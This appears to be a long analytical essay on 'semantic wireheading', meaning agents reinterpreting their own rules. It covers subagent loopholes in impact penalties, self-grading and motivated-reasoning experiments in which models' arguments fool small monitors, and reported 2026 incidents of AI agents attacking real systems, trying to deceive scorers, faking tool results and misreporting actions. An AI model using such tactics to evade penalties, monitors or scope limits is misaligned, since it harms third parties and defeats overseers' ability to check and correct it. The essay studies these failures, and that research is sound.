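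The robot can avoid the penalty as follows:

1. It builds a subagent from nearby parts, without changing its own distance from a teleporter. Its attainable reward stays at 0.729, so the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. This detail comes from Armstrong's longer 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The subagent can't help or hinder the robot during those turns, so the robot's attainable reward is still 0.729.
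3. It switches the subagent on and does nothing from then on. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the subagent does.
4. The subagent walks to a teleporter, becomes powerful and presses the blue button. The robot gets its reward.

In Armstrong's example, building the subagent is worthwhile whenever it takes at least three fewer turns than walking to the button. He designed the subagent by hand, so the example shows that the loophole exists but doesn't show that a trained agent would find it. Turner replied that there was "something important going on" and called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement.

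Only part of this case is semantic. The subagent is a real machine with real power, and "the agent" in the formula refers to the same robot throughout. The designers drew the boundary too narrowly, just as the makers of an earlier robot forgot to list dust under "dirt". The robot puts power outside that boundary, whereas in boundary dissolution the agent moves the boundary itself, so holding the boundary in place would not help here. It would be semantic wireheading if the robot had understood its rule to cover anything it built, and later decided that the rule covered only its own body.

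Armstrong's most extreme example comes closer to this. The robot builds a subagent around itself and stays boxed inside it. The subagent is committed to obeying the robot in circumstances that will never arise, and the robot never gives an order. The result is effectively the original robot with fewer restrictions, although the penalty still applies only to the part in the box.

An agent may not need a subagent. In another of Armstrong's examples, the penalty stops a robot from walking near a red button because the robot could easily turn and step on the button. If the robot first disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past. The penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can reduce it by giving up options it never meant to use.

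### Repairs to the penalty

One repair is to look further ahead. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses "inaction rollouts", which compare what would happen over many turns if the agent did nothing after its action with what would happen if it had not acted at all. Armstrong considers rollouts that use any standby policy, not just inaction. His subagent protects the robot's attainable reward as long as the robot follows the standby policy, and acts freely once the robot deviates from it. In reality the robot stands still, so if the standby policy is anything else, the subagent is free immediately. If the standby policy is to stand still, the subagent can't distinguish the imagined case from the real one, and the trick fails.

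Another repair compares the world with one in which the robot had never acted. The subagent must then keep the robot's attainable reward near its original level, but it can often become powerful itself while doing so. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent gain more power than the penalty should allow, but not lose more. This is a bigger problem for AUP, which is meant to limit power, than for relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for making states harder to reach.

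A more direct fix would count the subagent's abilities as the robot's own, but the designer would then have to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong compares a subagent programmed to go straight past the red button with a boulder rolling past it. Physics determines both paths, whether through a program or through momentum. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it tried, and it is hard to say why the same question makes sense for the subagent.

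Koen Holtman, commenting on Armstrong's post, considered deleting the term for doing nothing, Qᵢ(s, ∅). He argued that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. He compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase, which depends partly on the son's age. Holtman thought a robust measure would need this kind of detail about the world. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a "red herring".

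*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ, the strictness of the penalty, while the agent is running, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Raising λ would have no effect in Armstrong's example, because the penalty there is zero. But the method also allows other scores in place of the Q-values, and a score that registered the subagent would make the penalty nonzero, so raising λ would increase it.

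### Which copies count

A robot that can build a subagent may also be able to copy itself, and then it may be unclear which machine "I" refers to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) describes a computer program that buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and arranges to be suspended before the draw. If it loses, it wakes up as usual. If it wins, a trillion copies wake up, see that they have won, and merge back into one after ten seconds.

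The expected number of winning copies is a trillion times one in a billion, or 1,000, and the expected number of losing copies is just under 1. Winners therefore make up about 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, of the program's expected successors, although its chance of winning is still one in a billion. In an ordinary lottery held once, a single loser will almost certainly wake up and there will be no winners. Yudkowsky makes the lottery quantum so that each ticket wins somewhere on the "many-worlds" view of physics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality.

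Suppose the program's goal is "make it likely that I win". Copying achieves nothing if the program counts draws, but takes it from near-certain failure to near-certain success if it counts successors. A program that has always counted successors is just pursuing a strange goal, but one that switches from counting draws to counting successors because the new count is more favorable is committing semantic wireheading. As with Armstrong's subagent, the plan involves a real change, since a win would produce a trillion copies, but that change doesn't make a win more likely.

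Yudkowsky asks what the program should expect to see when it wakes up, and sets out five replies.

| Reply | Chance of seeing a win after 5 seconds | Chance after 15 seconds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies carry more weight, even after they merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | The program can steer its own experience with computing power |
| More copies carry more weight, but only while they exist | 99.9% | One in a billion | The chances no longer combine in the usual way |
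| No future program is "me" in any special sense | No answer | No answer | The program has no special reason to care about its own future |
| Extra copies carry no extra weight | One in a billion | One in a billion | The program could use slightly different copies instead |
| Copying divides weight, as quantum branching does | One in a billion | One in a billion | Nobody knows a matching rule for copied programs |

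Nick Bostrom suggested the reply in the second row to Yudkowsky. Whether a program has won or lost does not change between 5 and 15 seconds. By the usual rules, the chance of seeing a win after 15 seconds should be (1 × 0.999) + (0 × 0.001) = 0.999. Bostrom's reply gives one in a billion instead, so accepting it means abandoning those rules.

Another approach is to ask what the program should do. A comment under *on the anthropic trilemma* argues that beliefs should "pay rent in decision making", and *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* replaces questions about anticipation with choices, such as whether to give up a chocolate bar so that a copy can have two. Whether a program would pay to make copies of itself shows which outcomes it counts. Suppose the prize is $1 million and arranging the copies costs $5. A program that wants money expects a tenth of a cent from the ticket whether or not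 it makes copies, so it won't pay. A program that wants as many copies as possible to see "You won!" expects 1,000 of them if it makes the copies, so it may well pay.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had thought about the problem since 1997 favours updateless decision theory, in which anticipation plays no part. But the commenter notes that many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. Someone facing torture in an hour could make many copies who will not be tortured, and it isn't clear whether that person would then have less to fear or would only have added people who won't be tortured. Twelve years later, the commenter knew of no significant progress.

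A designer could try to settle the matter by naming one true successor. In *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025), McFadzean argues that attempts to do this by causal continuity, originality, location or hardware each either rely on the word "me" again or fail to single anyone out. His project's *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* concludes that self-reference fails when an agent branches or duplicates. That is too strong as a practical claim, because a designer can stipulate that only the program on the original computer counts. Under that rule, however, the program no longer has a successor that counts once the first upgrade moves it to a new computer.

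Dividing the weight among copies avoids this problem and also defeats the lottery plan. If a trillion winners share the weight that one winner would have had, their total weight is still one in a billion. But sharing weight also lets a robot discount its violations by copying itself. If it sends five copies to clean five houses and one breaks a vase, only a fifth of the robot has broken its rule. With enough copies, the robot could treat any single broken vase as negligible.

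### Harm in branches of small weight

In McFadzean's "measure reinterpretation", an agent begins with the rule "avoid outcomes where H occurs", where H is some harm, and assumes that only one outcome will happen. It then adopts a branching picture of the world, like the many-worlds view, in which every outcome happens and each branch has a weight, or measure. The rule becomes "H occurs only in branches of small weight", so the agent can excuse H wherever the weight is small.

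The agent does need to change its rule, because if every possible outcome happens in some branch, the harm happens somewhere whatever the agent does, and no plan can satisfy the old rule. A faithful translation of the rule would preserve the agent's choices. If the robot used to accept a risk of one in 1,000 that a trip would break a vase, it could now accept a total weight of one in 1,000 for the branches where the vase breaks. *Key Concepts* distinguishes this weight, or measure, which it treats as physical, from credence, the agent's own degree of belief. The robot could therefore still be mistaken about the weight, as it could about the risk.

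The agent could cheat by reinterpreting "small". It could raise its limit from 0.1% to 5%, or keep a limit of 5% but apply it to each branch separately. Suppose a plan leads to harm in branches with a total weight of 10%. If the agent also records an irrelevant random digit, each harmful branch divides into ten, none with a weight above 1%. Each branch is then within the limit, but the harmful branches still have a total weight of 10%.

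The robot could also apply the limit to each trip separately. A trip with a 1% risk of breaking a vase is well within a limit of 5%, but over 100 independent trips the risk of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even after a vase breaks, the robot can say that it is in a low-weight branch, because the rule no longer depends on what happened, only on what was likely. An agent that believes in ordinary chance rather than quantum branching can make the same excuses.

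McFadzean reports that the ATI also blocks measure reinterpretation, but the result depends on how the agent matches old situations to new ones. Each old situation was a single outcome, while each new one is a set of weighted branches. If a set counts as "H occurs" whenever any branch contains H, the ATI rules out every plan with any risk of H. If the label instead depends on what happens in the branches with most of the weight, the ATI allows a plan that leads to harm in branches with 49% of the weight. The invariant doesn't specify which way of matching to use.

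The refinement symmetry invariant gives no clear protection either. *Refinement Symmetry Invariant (RSI)* calls both branching and changes of self-model "survivable" for that invariant. *Adversarial Refinement Attacks*, which has the same date, reports that the invariant detects neither boundary dissolution nor measure reinterpretation.

Keeping the original picture has drawbacks too. If the robot had to rule out every outcome in which something breaks, it would never leave its charger, since any trip carries some risk. It would also have to reject the branching picture even if physics supported it.

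### The same act with different baselines

A side-effect penalty compares the current state of the world with a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing on its latest step.

They built small grid worlds that show how these baselines differ. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. The sushi disappears when the diner eats it, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent that compares the world with that outcome counts the intact vase as a side effect. It rescues the vase, collects its reward, and puts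 the vase back on the belt to break.

The table shows what counts as a side effect under each baseline. Krakovna and colleagues mention the coffee example as a problem with comparing each step to doing nothing.

| What happens | Compared with the start | Compared with never acting | Compared with doing nothing this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner eats the sushi | Yes | No | No |
| A rescued vase stays in one piece | No | Yes, on every step | Only on the step when the agent rescues it |
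| The agent spills coffee while driving on a winding road | Yes | No, because the car would have crashed | No, because the car would crash |

Penalizing side effects against a badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than having no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world. Agents that penalized lost reachability or changes in attainable utility relative to the starting state scored 0. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while several penalties that used never acting as the baseline lowered the score to 0.

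Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in five tests of their own. AUP passed all five when it compared each action with doing nothing instead and looked several steps ahead. When they changed only the baseline, AUP failed two tests if it compared against the starting state and one if it compared against never having acted at all.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the baseline and the agents couldn't change it, so the failures were not semantic wireheading. But every row of the table has at least one baseline under which the event goes unpenalized at a given moment, so an agent that could choose a new baseline for each event could avoid the penalty for every event in the table. It would still be penalized for knocking over a vase in an otherwise still room, which is a side effect under all three baselines. Changing the baseline helps an agent avoid penalties most when the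 world is already changing without it.

Fixing the baseline stops the agent from switching baselines, but each fixed choice here has a drawback. Comparing the world with its starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent ordinary changes, and comparing it with how things would be if the agent had never acted gives it a reason to undo its own good work. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step did best in the grid worlds, but it also lets Armstrong's robot switch on a subagent and then stand still without penalty.

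For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's action with following the road rather than with doing nothing, so that the spilled coffee would count. But they note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task, and "following the road" would not be a useful one once the agent had parked the car and started to unload it.

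## Language models that grade themselves or reinterpret their rules

Most of the agents described so far have been thought experiments or programs in small grid worlds. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a more direct test because they take their rules in ordinary words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can give a model a reason to read a rule loosely and then look at what it writes about the rule.

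### Models that set their own reward

The earlier comparison of two cleaning robots, one with a strict meaning of "dirt" and the other with a loose one, suggested that training favours the loose meaning only when the robots score themselves. Africa and Ting made a similar comparison with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They start with a lemma about when wireheading earns more reward than honest work. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and three conditions hold: some manipulating action always produces the maximum observed reward, whatever the true state of the world; that action is available in every state; and honest work on the task earns less than the maximum on average. Then manipulation beats honest work at every step, by at least the gap between 1 and the best average reward from honest work. If that average is 0.8, an agent that works honestly for one step loses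 at least 0.2. It can't make up the loss later, because an agent that always manipulates earns the maximum at every later step.

The lemma describes the best policy for an agent that maximizes only observed reward, so it doesn't show that training will find that policy. It also doesn't imply that the agent's work will get worse. If a model submits an answer with its own grade, and that grade is the reward, a good answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1.

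Africa and Ting gave the models three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, the external measure of accuracy was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm made the model's output more likely if its reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

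| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so only the source of the reward differs between them.

When Llama summarized articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose close to 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, grade inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. In the Honest condition, where grades earned no reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

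Letting the grade set the reward had an effect of 0.37 (0.92 minus 0.55), which combines higher grades and worse summaries. If the Honest models summarized about as accurately as the Control models, at 0.20, they gave themselves an average grade of about 0.75. The Selfgrade models, whose accuracy was 0.05, gave themselves about 0.97. On this rough calculation, higher grades account for 0.22 of the effect and worse summaries for the other 0.15.

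The 0.55 may also exaggerate how overconfident the models were. Good summaries often score well below 1 on ROUGE because they can use different words from the reference. A model that gave a decent summary 0.75 could be right by an ordinary reader's standard and still show an inflation of 0.55. This might partly explain why summaries showed the most inflation. Africa and Ting hypothesize instead that a model expects less reward from honest work on an ambiguous task, so a guaranteed reward becomes attractive sooner.

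Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but its accuracy was still about 0.75. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But accuracy was not rewarded in the Selfgrade condition. A simpler explanation seems to be that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and nothing in the training made it stop.

The experiment shows that a model will raise a number when the number is its reward, but it doesn't show that either model changed its standard for a good summary. The grades would be the same whether a model had learned to write a high grade after any summary, like the robot that overwrites its reward register, or had come to regard poor summaries as good ones, like the robot that decides dust is not dirt.

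A researcher could separate them by showing the trained model pairs of summaries by other writers and asking which is better, with no grade or reward. If the model chose as well as it did before training, training would not have changed its standard. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because training that ruins a model's summaries could also damage its judgement without making that judgement more lenient. The researcher would have to check whether the model now accepted summaries it used to reject or had become erratic.

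Africa and Ting add that cutting the link between grade and reward might not be enough for a more capable model. If the model understood that people use its self-assessments to decide whether to deploy it, it could still have a reason to inflate them.

### Models that argue around their principles

A grade alone reveals little about how a model interprets its goal. Howe and Carroll (2025) got more direct evidence in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained models to behave in one way, gave them written principles that required the opposite, and read how the models reasoned about the conflict. They call the result motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants.

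Howe and Carroll used Llama 3 8B Instruct and three sets of prompts: 300 harmful requests that a model should refuse, 288 choices between a safe option and a risky one, and 299 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They trained one model to comply with the harmful requests. For each set of choices, they trained two models, one to prefer each option, which made five settings in all. They kept about a fifth of the prompts for testing.

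In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. A scoring procedure picked out the best and the worst, and a training algorithm then pushed the model towards the best and away from the worst. The model wrote its reasoning, or "chain of thought", before each answer, but Howe and Carroll did not directly reward or penalise its content. In the four settings with choices, the score depended on the final recommendation, apart from a small penalty for using the wrong format.

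Models received a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to their training, only at the test stage. For example, the model that had learned to comply with harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering. In all five settings, models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their reasoning about it became more strained. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and help combat racism. Another had instructions to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate reward. To support this, it misread a principle about helpfulness and played down a principle about creating value by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

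Howe and Carroll used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5. All 50 examples came from a single setting and a single stage of training, so the check provides little evidence about the other four settings.

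The ratings also don't separate reinterpretation from other kinds of bad argument. The judge looked for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, so a model could earn a 5 by changing what a principle means, by accepting the principle and inventing a fact to get round it, or by being evasive. The racist essay example rests mostly on an implausible prediction about the essay's effects. Misreading the principle of helpfulness is a clearer case of reinterpretation. Nobody knows how many of the high ratings involved reinterpretation.

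Semantic wireheading requires a rule to admit something it once excluded, and a second part of the experiment provides relevant evidence. Howe and Carroll asked a small monitor to decide whether each answer was in line with the constitution. The monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they had started from, without the extra training. They counted the cases in which it flagged a violation after seeing only the constitution and the answer, but approved the same answer after also seeing the trained model's reasoning. The number of these cases rose over training on every task.

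In those cases, the model in its original state interpreted the principles as ruling out the answer. That interpretation is about the closest thing the experiment has to a record of the old meaning. The written argument was enough to change the verdict of a model that had no reward at stake.

This count leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation it would otherwise have missed, so it doesn't show that the monitor did worse overall. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor instead, the reasoning fooled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. They don't find this very reassuring, since companies commonly use small models as monitors to save time and money. Having the small monitor pass uncertain cases to a larger one wouldn't solve the problem, because it wouldn't pass on the cases in which the reasoning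 had persuaded it.

The prompts may have encouraged rationalization, because in the four settings with choices they asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in a single response, with the instruction to go through the principles already in the prompt. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the constitution directly. This increased compliance on average, but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on.

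Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so there are no error bars, and they used only one small model. They also trained it entirely on data that contradicted its later instructions. They doubt that a leading company would do this, and they leave open what would happen if only 5% of the data contradicted the instructions.

Training models in opposite directions on the same choices resembles the test suggested earlier for the two diamond agents, one maximising diamond and the other minimising it. Whether a model had learned to play safe or to take risks, it argued against principles favouring the opposite choice. So the direction of the argument depended on the training, not on anything special about safety. But because the two models received different principles, their readings can't be compared directly. A closer match to the diamond test would give both models the same vague principle,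 such as "act in the user's long-term interest". If each model read it as supporting the option it had learned to prefer, the training would have influenced at least one of the readings.

### What agents made of "in scope" and "simulated" in 2026

Outside such experiments, evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents (here, language models that act through tools such as a command line) went beyond what their testers had allowed. Several occurred in 2026, mostly in cybersecurity tests. There are at least three possible explanations when an agent attacks a system without permission.

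| Explanation | What the agent takes to be true | If it learns that the target is real and off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | The target is simulated, or is on the list of permitted targets | It stops |
| Knowing breach | The attack is against the rules | It already knew, and may continue |
| Bent reading | The rules, properly understood, allow the attack | It finds another reading that allows the attack |

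Only the last of these could be semantic wireheading.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program by using one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, or "flag", as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had an impossible task, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

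The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these tags in detail.

The agents seem to have known that they were exceeding their scope. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible, its peers were taking part, and it should continue. Neither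 agent had changed what "in scope" meant. A few agents held back, including one that called the activity malicious, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

The agents also seem to have kept a strict idea of success. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag without using the specified weakness. But they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned". OpenAI had not set up any such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a judge that didn't exist. With a looser idea of success, they could have submitted the flag and passed. Their strictness may have come from what they thought the scorer would accept rather than from any view of their own, but either way they tried to tamper with the reward without changing what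 they meant by success.

The case of "authorized" is less clear. Some agents came to treat the shared message board as an authority that could give or refuse permission. One found login details for a cloud service and noted that the board had placed no hold on using them. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked for consent on the board, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it. The user had given none of these agents permission to use stolen credentials. If an agent first took "authorized" to mean "permitted by the user" and later took it to mean "not vetoed by the board", its meaning had changed and the rule had become easier to satisfy.

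Another possible explanation is that the agents made an innocent mistake about who was in charge. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, so they may have taken messages on the board for instructions. The agents' reasoning doesn't show whether they made this mistake or settled on a convenient reading, and the same agent could have done both.

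The same shift also appeared in the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in the time available. In one case, an agent under investigation had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous label. An AI reviewer suggested that an earlier analysis may have overstated how worrying this was, because the agent had the board's approval. Wijk and colleagues found that the reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, much as the small monitor did in Howe and Carroll's experiment.

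#### Claude in a test that was not simulated

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access, but a configuration error made both statements false.

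These models started with a factual mistake that someone else gave them, then acted differently. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Like the cleaning robot that learned the dark patch on the floor was a knot in the wood, it corrected a belief and kept the same rule.

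Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the system was real, so the original mistake can't explain everything it did. It may have knowingly broken the rule, or it may have taken its instructions to cover real systems too. A third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that people downloaded onto 15 real systems within an hour. It could have done this whether or not it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic says the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse but had their normal safety training, so they were not built to comply with any request.

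"Simulated" also differs from "authorized" because whether a server is simulated is a question of fact. An agent that keeps believing a server is simulated because it wants to continue is engaging in wishful thinking. It would be semantic wireheading if the agent stretched the word, for instance by deciding that a real company's server counts as "simulated" because it turned up during an exercise. A tester could use a version of the diamond test to check whether the agent's belief was sincere, by giving the same evidence to a copy that gains nothing by continuing.

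#### Astra and the unlisted target

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, produced the reported reasoning that comes closest to loosening a rule. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it before release in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested on a smaller set.

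Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Acting on either reason makes the rule easier to satisfy. Suppose a network has ten systems, and the instructions list two as in scope and forbid one by name. Treating everything not forbidden as permitted raises the number of systems the agent may attack from two to nine. The appeal to harmlessness has the same form as the robot's excuse about dormant rooms, because it changes "do not act outside the scope" to "do not act outside the scope if it would do harm".

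Astra's reasoning changed how much the rule demanded, not what "in scope" meant, since Astra had first written that the action was out of scope. In some tests, the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment, and Astra sometimes attacked even then. In those runs, the thought that nobody had forbidden the action can't have been a reading of the instructions in any ordinary sense. Comparing attack rates with and without that statement would show how much ambiguity in the instructions had mattered in the other runs.

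The institute noted that Astra may have been influenced by awareness that it was in a simulation. If Astra believed that no real system was at risk, its claim of harmlessness was true, but it still disregarded an instruction that applied whether or not anyone came to harm. The institute counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization. It went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks,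 and that Jain described the difficulty of balancing persistence with staying within limits.

That balance suggests one way training could loosen a rule. If training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, the model may come to treat a limit on its authority as another obstacle. This is a conjecture, because the published descriptions of GPT-6.1 Astra concern its behaviour, and overstepping a limit looks the same whether the model misunderstood it, ignored it or had come to read it more narrowly.

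### Whether the written reason caused the act

All of this evidence is limited because a model's stated view of its work or its rules may not have influenced what it did. The problem is obvious in Africa and Ting's experiment, since a grade that earns a reward is poor evidence of what the model thinks of a summary. The problem is harder to see when the model writes several paragraphs of argument.

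Howe and Carroll call a model's argument for its answer faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and motivated if that process was biased towards a conclusion fixed in advance. An argument can be both if it accurately records a biased line of thought. It can also be careful and balanced but unfaithful, if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Breaking a rule counts as semantic wireheading only if the model does it because it has persuaded itself that the rule allows the act. If it would have acted the same way without that argument, the new reading may be just a rationalization, and the rule may still mean to the model what it always did.

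In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the models learned to prefer the risky option, or the immediate one, before they had seen any constitution, so an argument about the constitution can't have created that preference. At most, it removed an obstacle to acting on it. A researcher could test this by having the trained model answer under the same constitution without writing any reasoning first. If the model broke the principles just as often, the argument had no effect on its choices.

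Transcripts of long tasks are better evidence in one respect. Howe and Carroll cite work by Emmons and colleagues suggesting that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model can't do the task without it. An agent can hardly help run an attack that lasts for days without writing down its plans, so the plans in the Hugging Face transcripts probably guided what the agents did. But an agent can carry out an attack without writing an excuse for it, so the reasoning is least reliable about how the agent understood its permission, which is the question here.

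A model's admission that it is breaking a rule is better evidence of its reasoning than an excuse would be. Howe and Carroll showed that an excuse can persuade a monitor, so a model might learn to write excuses whether or not it acts on them. An agent that writes "this is out of scope" and carries on gains nothing by writing it. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were keen to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. The evidence that many of them knowingly broke the rules is therefore fairly strong. If the same agents had argued that the attack was allowed, their arguments would have been weaker evidence that they had reinterpreted the rules.

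The evidence is still incomplete. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so some of the published evidence is paraphrase. Their AI reviewers made errors, and the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

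A model's reading of a rule may also have changed even if the model never argues for the new reading. A model argues about a rule while the rule still seems to forbid what it is about to do. Once the rule's meaning has changed, the model has nothing to argue about. The robot that no longer counts dust as dirt doesn't explain why it leaves the dust, just as it doesn't explain why it leaves the furniture. If an agent's idea of "authorized" had loosened during training, it might call an action "authorized" without explanation, or not mention permission at all.

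Training could also remove the signs that do appear. Howe and Carroll cite Baker and colleagues' finding that models penalized for the content of their reasoning can learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If a company penalized strained arguments about its rules, its model might keep breaking the rules without writing anything suspicious.

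## People and institutions that redefine their own standards

A model may come to read a rule more loosely without writing anything that shows it. An outsider can still look for the change by fixing the definition and seeing whether the verdict changes. Psychologists have done this with people's ratings of themselves, and inspectors have done it with police records. The results show what happens when someone else's standard replaces the one a person or institution has been using. They can't show that a trained AI system would behave the same way, because people have reputations to protect and institutions have many members with different motives.

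### Flattering definitions

In one survey, 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. They could all be right if each meant something different by good work, although Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) say this perception "cannot possibly be true". Suppose ten professors each excel at a different thing, such as lecturing, supervising students or winning grants. All ten are right to say they are above average if each judges academic work by their own speciality, but at most five can be in the top half if they all judge it by lecturing.

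Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, tested whether this freedom explains why people rate themselves so highly. People gave themselves more flattering ratings on ambiguous traits such as "sophisticated", which can describe many kinds of behaviour, than on narrow ones such as "punctual". But people also get clearer feedback about being late than about being unsophisticated, so they may rate their punctuality less generously because they know more about it.

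Another of their experiments avoids the problem by changing who defines the trait. When people wrote down their own criteria before rating themselves, their ratings stayed about the same. When they had to use someone else's list, they rated themselves lower. This comparison is informative because using someone else's list takes away a person's freedom to decide what "good driver" means without changing how well he drives or what he remembers of his driving. The first result suggests that making a definition explicit does little good if the person it applies to wrote it.

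If people rate themselves lower when they have to use someone else's criteria, that doesn't show that they changed a definition to suit themselves. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a father who thinks good drivers are cautious and a son who thinks they have quick reactions. Each would consider himself the better driver. The father may have favoured caution because he was already cautious, or he may have driven cautiously because he thought good drivers did. In the second case he was pursuing his goal, like a robot that counts dust as dirt and sweeps it up, but his rating would still fall if he had to use his son's criteria.

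*Idiosyncratic trait definitions* has evidence closer to a change of meaning. In its five studies, people who called themselves dominant tended to define dominance by its desirable side, while people who did not tended to define it by its undesirable side. When experimenters led participants to describe themselves more flatteringly, participants tended to do so by revising their idea of the trait. The definition followed the conclusion, as semantic wireheading requires. But bringing good or bad examples of dominant behaviour to mind also changed how people rated themselves, so a rating can shift just because someone is thinking of different examples.

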